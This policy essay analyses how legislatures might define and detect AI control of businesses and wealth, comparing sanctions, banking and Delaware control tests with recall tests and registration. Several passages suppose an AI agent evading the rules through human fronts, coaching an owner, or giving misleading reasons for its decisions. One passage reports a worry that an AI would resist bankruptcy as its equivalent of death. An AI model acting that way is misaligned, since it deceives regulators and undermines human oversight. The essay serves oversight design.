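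A definition limited to software that infers would exclude index funds, but it would draw odd lines within the other five activities. Suppose one wholesaler's software reorders kettles when stock falls to a fixed level, and another's reorders them based on sales forecasts. Both owners keep the profit and can switch off the software at any time, but only the second business might count as AI-controlled. A person fronting for an AI agent could also evade the definition by having the agent write new fixed rules each night for a simple program to follow the next day.

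The word "management" is also ambiguous. When a pension fund decides to sell 100,000 shares and a program makes hundreds of small decisions about when and at what price to sell them, a court could reasonably say that either one determined how the fund managed its shares. Lending is an even harder case. A bank's loans are its assets, and the German lender in the *SCHUFA* case drew strongly on a credit score that software had produced, so under the broad wording an AI system might control the lender's whole loan book.

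Nearly all these businesses resemble version C of the test firm, where the AI acts alone within limits that a person has set. A person owns the assets, benefits from them and can take them back, but none of these facts affects whether the broad wording applies.

### How many firms use AI

Surveys of AI use give a rough idea of how many businesses a broad definition might catch. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17 and 20 per cent of American firms used AI from December 2025 to May 2026. The survey counts any firm that reports using AI in any business function in the past two weeks, including a shop that uses a chatbot to write its advertisements.

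About 37 per cent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with under 20 per cent of those with four or fewer. Use also varied by industry, from about 34 per cent of firms in finance and insurance to about 14 per cent in retail. The high rate in finance complicates a law about wealth, because banks and insurers manage a great deal of other people's money.

Counting firms understates how much of the economy is involved. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper based on the same survey, puts use at 18 per cent of firms, but 32 per cent when firms are weighted by number of employees. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, cites a higher figure from a survey of individuals, in which about 41 per cent reported using generative AI for work in November 2025. Part of the remaining gap may be staff who use AI without their employers counting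 it. If so, a firm that had to declare how far AI determined its decisions might unknowingly give a wrong answer.

None of these figures measures control. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 57 per cent of the firms that used AI did so in three or fewer functions, most often sales, and a firm can use AI in sales without giving it access to the firm's bank account.

Figures on AI agents are more relevant, because agents act as well as advise. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) found that 40 per cent of companies with revenue of at least $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, compared with 27 per cent a year earlier. The result is based on 595 respondents from companies of that size, and McKinsey is a consultancy that advises businesses on adopting AI. Companies also tend to use agents in functions that do not directly handle money. According to IDM's *Agent Use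 Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, McKinsey's respondents most often reported scaling them in IT (12 per cent), knowledge management and software engineering.

Still, the trend matters to anyone drafting a law, because a definition based on how much AI contributes to decisions would cover more firms each year even if nobody amended it.

### When a sanctions test seemed to cover a whole country

The control test in British sanctions law may have reached much further than ministers intended. When the government sanctions a person, it freezes his assets and those of any company he owns or controls. He controls a company if it is reasonable to expect that he could, if he chose to and by whatever means, get most or significant parts of its affairs run as he wished. HM Treasury's *Ownership and Control Test in UK Financial Sanctions Regulations* (2026) explains that the government drafted the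 test broadly because sanctioned people hide behind trusts, chains of companies and proxies. An AI system using a human front poses much the same problem.

Britain sanctioned Vladimir Putin, Russia's president, in February 2022. In *Mints -v- PJSC National Bank Trust* (2023), the Court of Appeal raised the possibility that he controlled every company in Russia. Two Russian banks were suing Boris Mints and others in London. Some of the defendants wanted to halt the case because Britain had sanctioned one of the banks, and they argued that Putin controlled the other, National Bank Trust, through his office.

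The trial judge had held that political power of this kind did not count. She was concerned that the whole Russian economy might otherwise fall under the sanctions. Sir Julian Flaux, who gave the main judgment on appeal, thought she had added a limit that was not in the regulations. He said that if the plain words covered every Russian company, ministers and Parliament should change the wording. WorldECR (2023), a journal on trade controls, reported that he blamed the government for the absurdity, saying it had sanctioned the head of a command economy "without having thought through the consequences". The defendants lost on other grounds, so his remarks on control did not bind later courts.

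They alarmed people anyway, because paying a company that a sanctioned person controls can be a crime. Ten days after the judgment, the Treasury's sanctions office announced that it did not presume that a sanctioned official controlled the private companies in his country. In November 2023 the government added, in formal guidance, that Putin did not control every Russian business merely by being president. The High Court recounts both responses in *Re Fetisov & Yurov* (2025).

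The courts narrowed the test too. In *Litasco v Der Mond*, decided that same November, two companies that owed money to the Swiss subsidiary of a Russian oil company argued that Putin might control the subsidiary. Mr Justice Foxton accepted that Putin could probably seize it. But he read the test as covering influence a person already has, not control he could acquire. He pointed out that otherwise Putin would arguably control companies he had never heard of.

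That reading gave the words "if P chose to" little effect, as another judge, Nicholas Thompsell, noticed in *Hellard v OJSC Rossiysky Kredit Bank* (2024). He thought a power nobody had used yet could count, but only if the person could take control without anyone else's consent and without penalties that would probably deter him. Otherwise, he reasoned, a billionaire who could buy almost any company in the world would count as controlling all of them, and a robber who could make any shopkeeper obey him at gunpoint would count as controlling every shop.

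National Bank Trust was then back in court in *Re Fetisov & Yurov*. Two bankrupt men owed it about $900 million, and the trustees of their assets feared that paying the bank would break the law. In *Mints*, the banks had conceded that Putin or the governor of Russia's central bank could influence National Bank Trust in significant respects. This time the bank made no such concession. The judge found no evidence that Putin or the governor controlled it, and allowed the payment. The courts had applied the same words to the same bank and reached opposite answers in under 16 months.

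According to New Law Journal's *Sanctions judges favour realism over theory* (2026), the solicitor John Gibson believes that the cases now give businesses greater clarity. The barrister Victor Steinmetz is less reassuring in *Applying UK Sanctions to group structures* (2026), where he calls finding out who is really in charge "a highly factual exercise for which there are no shortcuts". He also explains that officials can reduce the effects of the law's breadth by licensing payments it would otherwise forbid, although applications can take a long time.

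The UK government can penalise a firm for breaking financial sanctions even if the firm had no reason to suspect it was doing so. HM Treasury suspects that this leads banks and others to turn away customers who merely look risky. If a bank faced a similar penalty for serving an AI-controlled company, it might close the accounts of any small business that automated its purchasing, even if the definition didn't cover that business.

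The Treasury has a fair argument for keeping unused power in the test. It gives the example of a sanctioned founder who hands his shares to three associates but keeps a legal right to replace most of the directors. He has not used the right, and the company seems to run without him, but he can retake control by sending a letter. An AI agent that has the only passwords to a firm's accounts, and has so far done everything the owner asked, is in a similar position.

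However, if lawmakers applied this kind of test to software, an agent that ten thousand firms had given their passwords to might count as controlling all of them. Thompsell's limits would help less than they did with the robber, because software can't be imprisoned. A court would do better to ask whether each owner could shut the agent out in time, which is again the power of recall.

### Colorado's first attempt and its second

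Colorado passed a law in 2024 with a broad test of how much AI contributes to a decision. It applied to AI that made, or was a "substantial factor" in making, a consequential decision about someone, such as whether to give them a job or a loan. Businesses covered by the law would have had to assess the risks of these tools and run programmes to manage them.

The law never took effect. National Law Review (2026) reports that Governor Jared Polis was already worried about it in 2024 and called for revisions. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026. Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) points to strong opposition from industry and the Trump administration, and Elon Musk's company x.AI challenged the law in court. On 14 May 2026 Polis signed a replacement, which had passed the House 57 to 6 and the Senate 34 to 1, according to LawFuel. The new law is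 due to take effect on 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) notes that the x.AI case could delay it.

The new law applies when automated tools "materially influence" a consequential decision. From the words alone, it is hard to see much difference between this and the old "substantial factor" wording, though Byte Back considers it narrower. A tool that is a substantial factor in refusing a loan has surely materially influenced the refusal. The law is more clearly limited by its requirements that the tool process personal data and help somebody make a decision about an individual, and by its exclusion of tools that use only public or anonymised information.

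The replacement law also drops compulsory risk assessments and management programmes, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. Each business at fault will pay according to its share of the blame, whereas the old law would have let a successful claimant recover the full amount from any one of them. The state's attorney general must write detailed rules before the law takes effect, so businesses do not yet know exactly what "materially influence" will mean.

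Colorado's experience suggests that a broad test can unite enough businesses against a law to defeat it before it takes effect, although some of the opponents would have fought any state regulation of AI. It doesn't show how many harmless tools the test would have caught, because the first law never applied to anyone.

Colorado limited its law to a list of decisions that can seriously affect people's lives, such as hiring and lending. Under either version, the test firm could let an AI buy all its kettles, because an order for kettles isn't a decision about a person. A law against AI-controlled wealth would be hard to limit in the same way, because an AI could build a fortune by trading kettles as easily as by making loans.

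### An objection from Missouri

Businesses have made a similar complaint about the bills on AI ownership. KBIA's *Missouri legislators are concerned about artificial intelligence, want regulations* (2026) describes a committee hearing on a state Senate bill that would stop AI systems from owning property or managing companies. Jared Hankinson of the Missouri Chamber of Commerce said that the bill's unclear definitions could invite litigation against businesses that develop AI tools, which would deter them from investing in the state.

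The bill's sponsor, Senator Mike Moon, argued that the state needed a framework so that people would know where the limits were and the technology could expand "within safe guidelines". He was making the general case for his bill and does not seem to have been answering Hankinson, but his argument also depends on clear definitions, because people can't know where the limits are without them.

The Chamber is right on that point, at least about the related House bills, which do not define "controlling" property. A creditor of a failed wholesaler could argue that the wholesaler's AI had controlled the stock and that the AI's developer should be liable for the losses. Even if the developer won, it would have to pay lawyers to argue over what the word means. Hankinson's warning about investment is harder to assess, because the Chamber represents businesses that the bill would regulate.

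### Why an accurate test would still flag mostly honest firms

Even if lawmakers solved all these problems and found a test that was nearly always right, it would flag far more honest firms than fronts when fronts are rare. As an invented example, suppose a country has 30 million firms, of which 3,000 are human fronts. A test that catches 90 per cent of the fronts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other firms would flag 2,700 fronts and about 300,000 honest firms.

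The test finds 2,700 fronts and misses 300. It also flags 1 per cent of the remaining 29,997,000 firms, which is 299,970. So it flags 302,670 firms in all, and the share of them that are fronts is:

2,700 ÷ 302,670 ≈ 0.9 per cent

An inspector who picked a flagged firm at random would have about a 1 in 112 chance of finding a front. The test is still useful, since her chance without it would be 1 in 10,000. But for half of the flagged firms to be fronts, the test could wrongly flag no more than 2,700 honest firms, or about one in every 11,000 honest firms. None of the tests in company or tax law is likely to be nearly that accurate, since judges can disagree for years about a single company.

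A broad definition might wrongly flag more than 1 per cent of firms. About a fifth of American firms use AI, and if the definition caught one in ten of those, it would wrongly flag about 2 per cent of all firms. In the example, that is some 600,000 firms, and fewer than 1 in 200 of the flagged firms would be fronts.

The harm done by 300,000 mistakes depends on what happens to a flagged firm. A letter with three questions is a nuisance, but if the bank freezes the firm's account while officials investigate, the owner may be unable to pay her staff. The country would also need about 1,400 inspectors to get through the flagged firms in a year, assuming each firm took one inspector a single day and an inspector worked 220 days a year. One day is very optimistic, given how long the tax cases took.

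One remedy is to test only large firms. Suppose that 300,000 of the 30 million firms have more than $10 million in assets, and the law exempts the rest. The table shows the original test and three versions of the large-firm test.

| Which firms the law tests | Fronts among them | Fronts flagged | Honest firms flagged | Fronts as a share of flagged firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 million | 3,000 | 2,700 | 299,970 | 0.9% |
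| Large firms, if fronts are no more common among them | 30 | 27 | about 3,000 | 0.9% |
| Large firms, if a fifth of all fronts are large | 600 | 540 | 2,994 | 15% |
| The same, if the test wrongly flags 2% of large firms | 600 | 540 | 5,988 | 8% |

The threshold cuts the number of honest firms wrongly flagged by about 99 per cent in the second and third rows, and by 98 per cent in the last. In the third row, 16 inspectors would be enough instead of 1,400. But the threshold makes a flag more reliable only if fronts are more common among large firms than among small ones. They might be, because an AI-run firm that never pays a dividend keeps all its profit and so tends to grow. The last row allows for the test making more mistakes about large firms, which seems likely if it responds to AI use. In the Census Bureau's survey, firms with at least 250 employees were nearly twice as likely to use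 AI as firms in general.

The drawback of the threshold is that it exempts many fronts from testing, including 2,400 of the 3,000 in the third row. The test misses another 60. Each exempt front has less than $10 million, but fronts can split their holdings to stay under a threshold like this, and 2,400 firms just below it could hold almost $24 billion between them.

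## Which designs come closest to avoiding both failures?

A definition of AI control can fail by missing people who front for an AI or by covering honest businesses. Lawmakers have at least five designs that might limit both failures. A good design would treat version E of the test firm, where the owner signs for a fixed fee, as AI-controlled. It would exclude versions A to C because their owners make real choices. It should probably exclude version D too, since its owner approves everything unread but keeps the profit and can dismiss the AI.

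### Graded presumptions

American banking law has had trouble with both failures. Its two bright-line rules, on holding 25 per cent of the votes and on choosing most of the directors, date from 1956. By 1970 Congress was worried that companies could arrange their investments to stay just under those lines, so it added a broader test of "controlling influence". A court later held that this requires only "the mere potential for manipulation of a bank". The test is hard to evade, but investors struggled to tell whether it covered them.

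The Federal Reserve, which supervises companies that own banks, responded with rebuttable presumptions. These are conclusions that the law draws from certain facts unless the person affected proves otherwise. Under the Federal Reserve's *Control and Divestiture Proceedings* (2020), an investor with more votes needs fewer other ties to a bank before officials presume that it is in control. With 5 per cent of the votes, it would also need a quarter of the seats on the board. With 15 per cent, it is enough that the investor's representative chairs the board. The 2019 proposal for the rule had a similar scale for business dealings:

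| Investor's share of the votes | Dealings that trigger the presumption, as a share of annual revenue or expenses |
|---|---|
| 5% or more | 10% or more |
| 10% or more | 5% or more |
| 15% or more | 2% or more |

On this scale, an investor with 6 per cent of the votes could sell a bank services worth 8 per cent of the bank's expenses. If the investor raised its stake to 10 per cent, the same contract would trigger the presumption. The proposal counted the revenue and expenses of either company, but the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2020) reports that the final rule counts only those of the company receiving the investment.

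Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Reserve Adopts Final Rule for Determining Control* (2020) lists nine such relationships, any one of which can be enough. If officials make a preliminary finding of control, the investor has 30 days to offer a plan to end the relationship, apply for approval or contest the finding. The investor can get a hearing if important facts are in dispute.

An AI has no votes, so a law on AI control would need another measure of control. It could combine the share of a firm's spending that goes ahead exactly as the AI proposed with warning signs, such as the registered owner getting a fixed fee, nobody being able to move the money without the AI, or no human having taken any profit for five years. One sign might be enough to show control if 90 per cent of spending follows the AI's proposals, while two might be needed if only half does.

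On those invented figures, the AI decides nearly all the spending in versions C, D and E, but only E has a warning sign from the start. If the owners in C and D reinvested all their profits for five years, the law would presume that an AI controlled their firms too. They could rebut the presumption by paying themselves a dividend.

Fronts can learn from a published scale what to hide. The owner in E, for example, could call her fee a salary and take a small dividend every four years. The Federal Reserve can still find control on the facts of a particular case, as Morrison Foerster's *Federal Reserve Issues Final Rule on Control Regulations* points out. But the Fed does not generally expect to do so when no presumption applies, and if it did so often, investors would be as uncertain as they were before 2020.

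A law can also reduce the harm from wrongly counting a firm or asset as AI-controlled by using a narrower definition of control when the consequences are more serious. Some commenters on the banking rule pointed out that a finding of control leads to a one-time notice under one statute and permanent supervision under another. The Federal Reserve did not extend its new presumptions to the notice requirement. A law on AI control could likewise use a broad definition to decide which firms receive a letter with questions, and a much narrower one to decide whose assets officials may freeze.

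### Delaware's return to thresholds

Delaware's company law recently moved from an open standard to thresholds. A shareholder who controls a Delaware company can owe duties to the other shareholders, so a great deal of litigation is about who counts as a controller. Under the old test, as Troutman Pepper Locke (2021) describes it, shareholders were controllers if they held more than 50 per cent of the shares, or if they held less but had "actual control", meaning that their voting and managerial power put them in practically the same position as a majority owner. Pollman and Will (2025) recount in *The Lost History of Transaction-Specific Control* how judges gradually gave less weight to shares and more to other signs of influence, and so treated shareholders with smaller and smaller stakes as controllers.

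In March 2025 the legislature put a definition into section 144 of its corporation law. *SB 21, § 144 and Controlling Stockholders* (2025) sets out three ways to qualify as a controlling stockholder:

- having a majority of the votes in elections for directors
- having the same power by contract or in some other way
- having at least a third of the votes, plus enough managerial authority to give the holder equivalent power.

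A man with 30 per cent of the votes cannot qualify in the last of these ways, however obediently the board follows him.

In *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group*, decided on 27 February 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court rejected a constitutional challenge to the new law and to its retroactive effect, according to WilmerHale's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Amendments to Delaware General Corporation Law* (2026). Klehr Harrison's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Validity of Amendments to Section 144* (2026) adds that the decision was unanimous. The shareholder who sued had argued that the law unlawfully restricted the jurisdiction of Delaware's Court of Chancery. The ruling therefore confirms that a legislature may set such a threshold, but gives little guidance on whether a third of the votes is the right one. Stradley Ronon's *Delaware Supreme Court Ruling Upholds Constitutionality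 of Increased Protections* argues that the law "effectively undid" years of decisions protecting minority shareholders.

Lawyers also disagree about whether the old test still applies. The new section lets controlling stockholders protect certain deals from lawsuits, for example by having independent directors approve them. Some professors argue that the definition decides only who can use this protection, and that for other purposes judges can still find that a stockholder with less than a third of the votes has control. *SB 21, § 144 and Controlling Stockholders* calls that claim "jaw-dropping". If the professors are right, Delaware now has a bright-line test in addition to the old, vague one.

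Past court decisions give a reason not to define control by a fixed share of votes. A 2026 post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog cites two Supreme Court decisions from the 1930s that refused to rule out control with less than a third of the votes. The justices also considered managerial roles, historical ties, financial dependence and contracts. *How to Evaluate Non-Majority Control* (2025) adds a 1957 decision that the chemical company DuPont could exercise control without a majority.

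Delaware's definition would handle the test firm badly even if it covered software. The owner in version E holds every vote, so the AI would count as controlling the firm only if her promise not to intervene also gave it power over who sits on the board. A legislature could set a floor better suited to AI, but whoever set up a front would then design it to fall just below that floor.

### A duty on the human side

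Officials would have an easier job if they did not have to prove that an AI was in charge. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) instead recommends that natural persons control AI systems, that AIs be registered, and that humans be able to read an AI's decisions in court, so that nobody can use the AI to avoid liability. Erik Hoel writes about consciousness, and Anthony Aguirre is president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI.

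A legislature could require every company to name natural persons who can show, if an official asks, that they control it. A company would be in breach if nobody could show this, whether an AI ran it or no one did.

Existing law is only a partial solution. The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* requires every director of a corporation to be a natural person, but it also protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees and carefully chosen experts. This protection is sensible, since no director of a large company could check every figure, but it means that having a human director is weak evidence of human control.

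Much would depend on what the named person has to show. If she must explain the firm's important decisions, the owner in C can explain her limits and the owner in B can explain why she refused a proposal. The owner in D would fail, although she has good reasons not to read the proposals. So would the owner in E, unless the AI coached her. Readable decisions would help an official question both of them, but an AI can write a clear reason for an order that isn't its actual reason.

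The strongest objection is the time this would take, because the duty falls on every company, including those with no AI at all. If 30 million firms each spent two hours a year on it, the total would be 60 million hours, about a year's work for 34,000 people. Requiring only a short signed declaration from most firms, and detailed answers from a random few, would reduce that burden. A person fronting for an AI system would still sign the declaration, but prosecutors would then have a specific false statement to prove, which is easier than proving who really ran the business.

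### Registered companies for AI

Other designs would let AI systems run companies openly and focus on identifying who is behind them. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose an "A-corp", a company that AIs run but identifiable humans must own. It could hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name.

Each A-corp would have a digital certificate, and its actions would have no legal effect without it. The owner would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could pass limited permissions to other AIs. If one of these AIs ordered 4,000 kettles without the certificate, the order would not legally be the company's. If it used the certificate, the supplier could trace the order to the human owners, who might be liable for any harm they could reasonably have prevented.

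Arbel and colleagues also expect the A-corp to make AIs easier to discipline. They argue that an AI needs money and computing power to pursue its goals, whatever those goals are. An AI manager would therefore avoid breaking the law if its company had to pay damages, and would avoid sharing the certificate with AIs that might waste its money. Badly organised A-corps would run out of resources and close.

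This argument is hard to reconcile with a law against AI wealth. The threat of losing the company's money influences an AI only if it expects to use that money for its own goals. If the owner left all the profit in the company, the AI could build up the fortune that the law is meant to prevent, but regularly taking all of it out would weaken the AI's incentive.

In *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026), the independent researcher Brensing proposes a two-tier structure in which an AI runs an operating company with a limited purpose, under a holding company that humans control. The holding company would bear the ultimate liability and could reverse the arrangement. Brensing presents this as a middle way between Bayern, who showed that American law might allow companies with no humans in charge, and LoPucki, who wanted to stop them. A pilot with limited companies in the European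 Union is under development.

If the holding company sets the purpose and decides what happens to the profits, the structure works much like De Beers, with the AI in Kimberley's role and the humans in London's. But Brensing himself warns that as AI systems become more autonomous, the people the law holds responsible may have less and less to do with the decisions. That could happen to the holding company's directors as easily as to the owner in D.

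Both kinds of company share the main problem with Delaware's draft, which is that the owner in E has no reason to register. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary adoption will not be enough. One answer is to make registration a condition of taking part in the economy, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes. Its register would tie each AI system to one or more legal persons. Officials could then withdraw an AI's authority, which the paper calls a "legal kill switch".

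This would work when one agent deals directly with another, because the supplier's software could refuse an agent without valid credentials, but not when the owner in E sends the order from her own email account. A legal person can also be a company, so the register would need another rule to ensure that the chain ended with a human.

### Could a human take everything back?

Under a law based on the power of recall, control would depend only on whether a human could, in practice, dismiss the AI and take the assets, not on how many proposals she reads or how much of the work the AI does. Similarly, a majority of shareholders in a Delaware corporation can usually remove the directors without giving a reason. Delaware directors can also sign a consent that takes effect up to 60 days later, but can withdraw it at any time before it takes effect.

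A right to dismiss the AI could exist only on paper, so somebody would have to test it. An inspector could arrive without notice and ask the owner to cancel the AI's access, change the passwords and move the firm's spare cash to an account that the AI cannot reach. The owner would then have to keep the business going for a week with other staff or different software. The owners in A to D should pass, provided that the owner in D has not unknowingly approved a change that removed her own access.

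The owner in E could pass the test and then return the money, as she could with a wallet key, but she might keep it. Suppose the firm has $2 million and there is a 10 per cent chance that she keeps it. Each test then loses $200,000 on average, which is all the profit the firm makes in a year in the earlier example. Over five annual tests, the chance that she keeps the money at least once is about 41 per cent. The test would work better against hired strangers than against devoted supporters of the AI.

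Dependence on the AI is a harder problem. An owner may be free to dismiss the AI but know that the firm would collapse within a month, because no person understands how the pricing works. On the FCC's reasoning about SNR and Northstar, she has no real choice. Yet a shop that could not survive without its accounting software is not controlled by that software. The week without the AI partly addresses this problem, because the owner may use a rival product instead. If she can, she needs an AI but does not depend on that particular one.

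An AI can be dismissed without being destroyed. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) argue that American law could require a reversible off-switch, which suspends a system and stores its state, even if courts one day recognised some AI systems as persons. They think permanent deletion would be harder to justify. A recall test requires only suspension, not deletion, so it might still work if the legal status of AI changed. But suspending an AI would not hand over the money, so the law would have to protect both the power to suspend the AI and the power to take back the money.

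### Limits by size or sector

A legislature could also apply any of these designs only to large or sensitive holdings. The Federal Reserve's presumptions, for example, cover only banks and related companies. Congress cared about control of banks because it wanted their owners to be financially strong and competent, and because it wanted to keep banking separate from other businesses.

Alexander and Caviola (2026) suggest narrow bans on AI access to, for example, bank accounts or the stock market. These bans cover few activities but could apply to a great many people. The owner in C lets her AI pay suppliers, so a ban on bank access would stop her from running her firm as she does now. The owner in E could still make every transfer herself, with the AI telling her what to pay.

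Sector limits also suit some dangers better than others. Restricting AI control of banks, power stations or weapons makers might prevent serious harm even if AI systems controlled a few wholesalers of household goods. Sector limits are less suited to limiting the total wealth that AI systems control, because those systems could still build up wealth in unrestricted sectors.

A size limit deals with that more directly and, as calculated earlier, greatly reduces the number of honest firms that officials would bother. Fronts could still split their holdings to stay under the limit, and the law could not simply add together all the firms that use the same AI model, because ten thousand unconnected shops might rent the same model, each to serve a different owner's aims.

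### The five designs side by side

The table applies each design to the test firm. A miss means the design fails to flag a firm that an AI controls, and a false catch means it flags one that a human controls. The size limit is $10 million and is combined with a recall test.

| Design | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded presumptions | Correct | Correct | Correct, unless she takes no profit for years | Correct, unless she takes no profit for years | Correct, if the fee comes to light |
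| Duty to show human control | Correct | Correct | Correct | False catch, if she must explain decisions | Correct, unless the AI coaches her |
| Compulsory registration of AI-run companies | Correct | Correct | False catch | Unclear, because she clicks on each deal | Miss, if she signs everything herself |
| Power of recall, with surprise tests | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct, unless she gives the money back |
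| Size limit | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct | Miss, because the firm has only $2 million |

The recall test comes closest, mainly because it separates D from E without measuring how carefully anyone reads. It is too disruptive to use on every company, so it would work better as the last of several steps. A size limit could determine which firms the law examines, and graded presumptions could identify the suspicious ones. A firm that wanted to rebut the presumption could then take the recall test, and the duty on the human side would make the firm's owner responsible for passing it.

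In the earlier example where a fifth of all fronts were large firms, a test flagged 540 fronts and 2,994 honest firms. If all of them then took a recall test, and 60 per cent of the fronts and 5 per cent of the honest firms failed it, the final findings would cover 324 fronts and about 150 honest firms. Roughly two thirds of those findings would be right, compared with 15 per cent before the recall test. But the country has 3,000 fronts, and most of those missed would be small firms that were never examined.

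None of the five designs does much about an owner who sincerely considers each of the AI's proposals and always agrees. She would pass a recall test and explain her decisions well. She might trigger a presumption by taking no profit, but a single dividend would rebut it.

### The case against drawing the line now

Alexander and Caviola call the bills against AI personhood premature. They do not want to give legal personhood to today's language models, but they think some form of it might help hold more advanced AI agents to account. If an agent needs money or computing power to pursue its goals, a court could influence it by threatening to take those resources away, much as fines influence companies. A ban on AI personhood would rule this out before anyone had tested it, and can be hard to repeal.

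They concede that an AI might use legal rights to build up wealth or political power at everyone else's expense, but add that a sufficiently powerful AI might do so without any legal status. They would prefer lawmakers to try narrow versions of AI legal status on a small scale first.

This is a stronger argument against a ban on personhood than against a recall test, which would not stop a later legislature from giving AI systems some legal status. It also counts somewhat against any definition of AI control, because lawmakers have little experience with real fronts. The best-documented AI-run businesses are experiments that their organisers can end.

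Some go further and argue that governments should welcome AI-owned companies because officials can supervise what they can see. In June 2026 Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed a "non-human corporation" that AI agents could own and run, with human shareholders optional. Several campaign groups have promoted similar ideas for years (Brakel, *Should AIs be people too?*, 2026). Milei argued that such companies would be inside the legal system, where officials could monitor them, fine them, seize their assets or dissolve them. Sidley makes a similar case in Daily Maverick's *The vexed spectre of awarding legal personhood to AI* (2026). He writes that a legal person is on "a leash", whereas an unnamed agent that drains a bank account is "a ghost" because there is nobody to summon.

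The Argentine bill may be more cautious than this suggests. In a personal blog post, *Neľudská osoba*, Lopušek says the bill still requires a human administrator and keeps directors liable.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari replied that legal personhood would give an AI a master key to the financial, economic and political systems, with no human left to hold accountable. The threat of prison, which deters human executives, would not deter software. Supporters of AI companies can answer that fines might work instead, if the AI needs money for its goals. According to Lopušek, Harari also worried that an AI facing bankruptcy would do almost anything to avoid it, since bankruptcy would be its equivalent of death. If he is right, the financial threat meant to keep the AI honest might also make it dangerous.

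Milei's argument also depends on registration attracting the companies that most need supervising. It might attract some, since an AI that could own a company openly would no longer need to pay a human front. The state could hold the power of recall in place of a human owner, because it could close the company and take its assets. But the more strictly officials used that power, the more reason an AI, or the person who set it up, would have to use a front instead.

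Hoel and Aguirre have a more basic objection, which applies even if every AI-owned company registers and obeys the law. They fear that people would lose power gradually, as each new right for AI systems made the next one easier to obtain. In *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"*, Hoel (2026) points out that over several centuries companies have gained many of the rights of persons, including the right to spend money on elections. An AI that runs a company can use all of these rights, and it could spend the company's money on campaigning for more.

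A slippery-slope argument needs some reason to think that people could not stop halfway. Human-run companies have long had most of these rights without getting the vote. Hoel's reason is that, unlike companies, AI systems are easy to mistake for people and can argue for their own rights. This is plausible, but how much it would influence voters and judges is a guess.

A gradual loss of power might not require new rights. Suppose every owner in a country could pass a recall test, but any firm that dismissed its AI would lose customers to rivals that kept theirs. Each owner would control her firm by any reasonable definition, but hardly any would use that control. Applying a rule to one company at a time would not reveal the problem.

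The two sides also disagree about whether to run small trials. Alexander and Caviola want them, and say a company run by AI agents might soon provide evidence of how the agents respond to legal incentives. Delaware's proposed AI company would be such a trial. Hoel calls proposals like it "shortsighted" and thinks they could start the slide in 2027.
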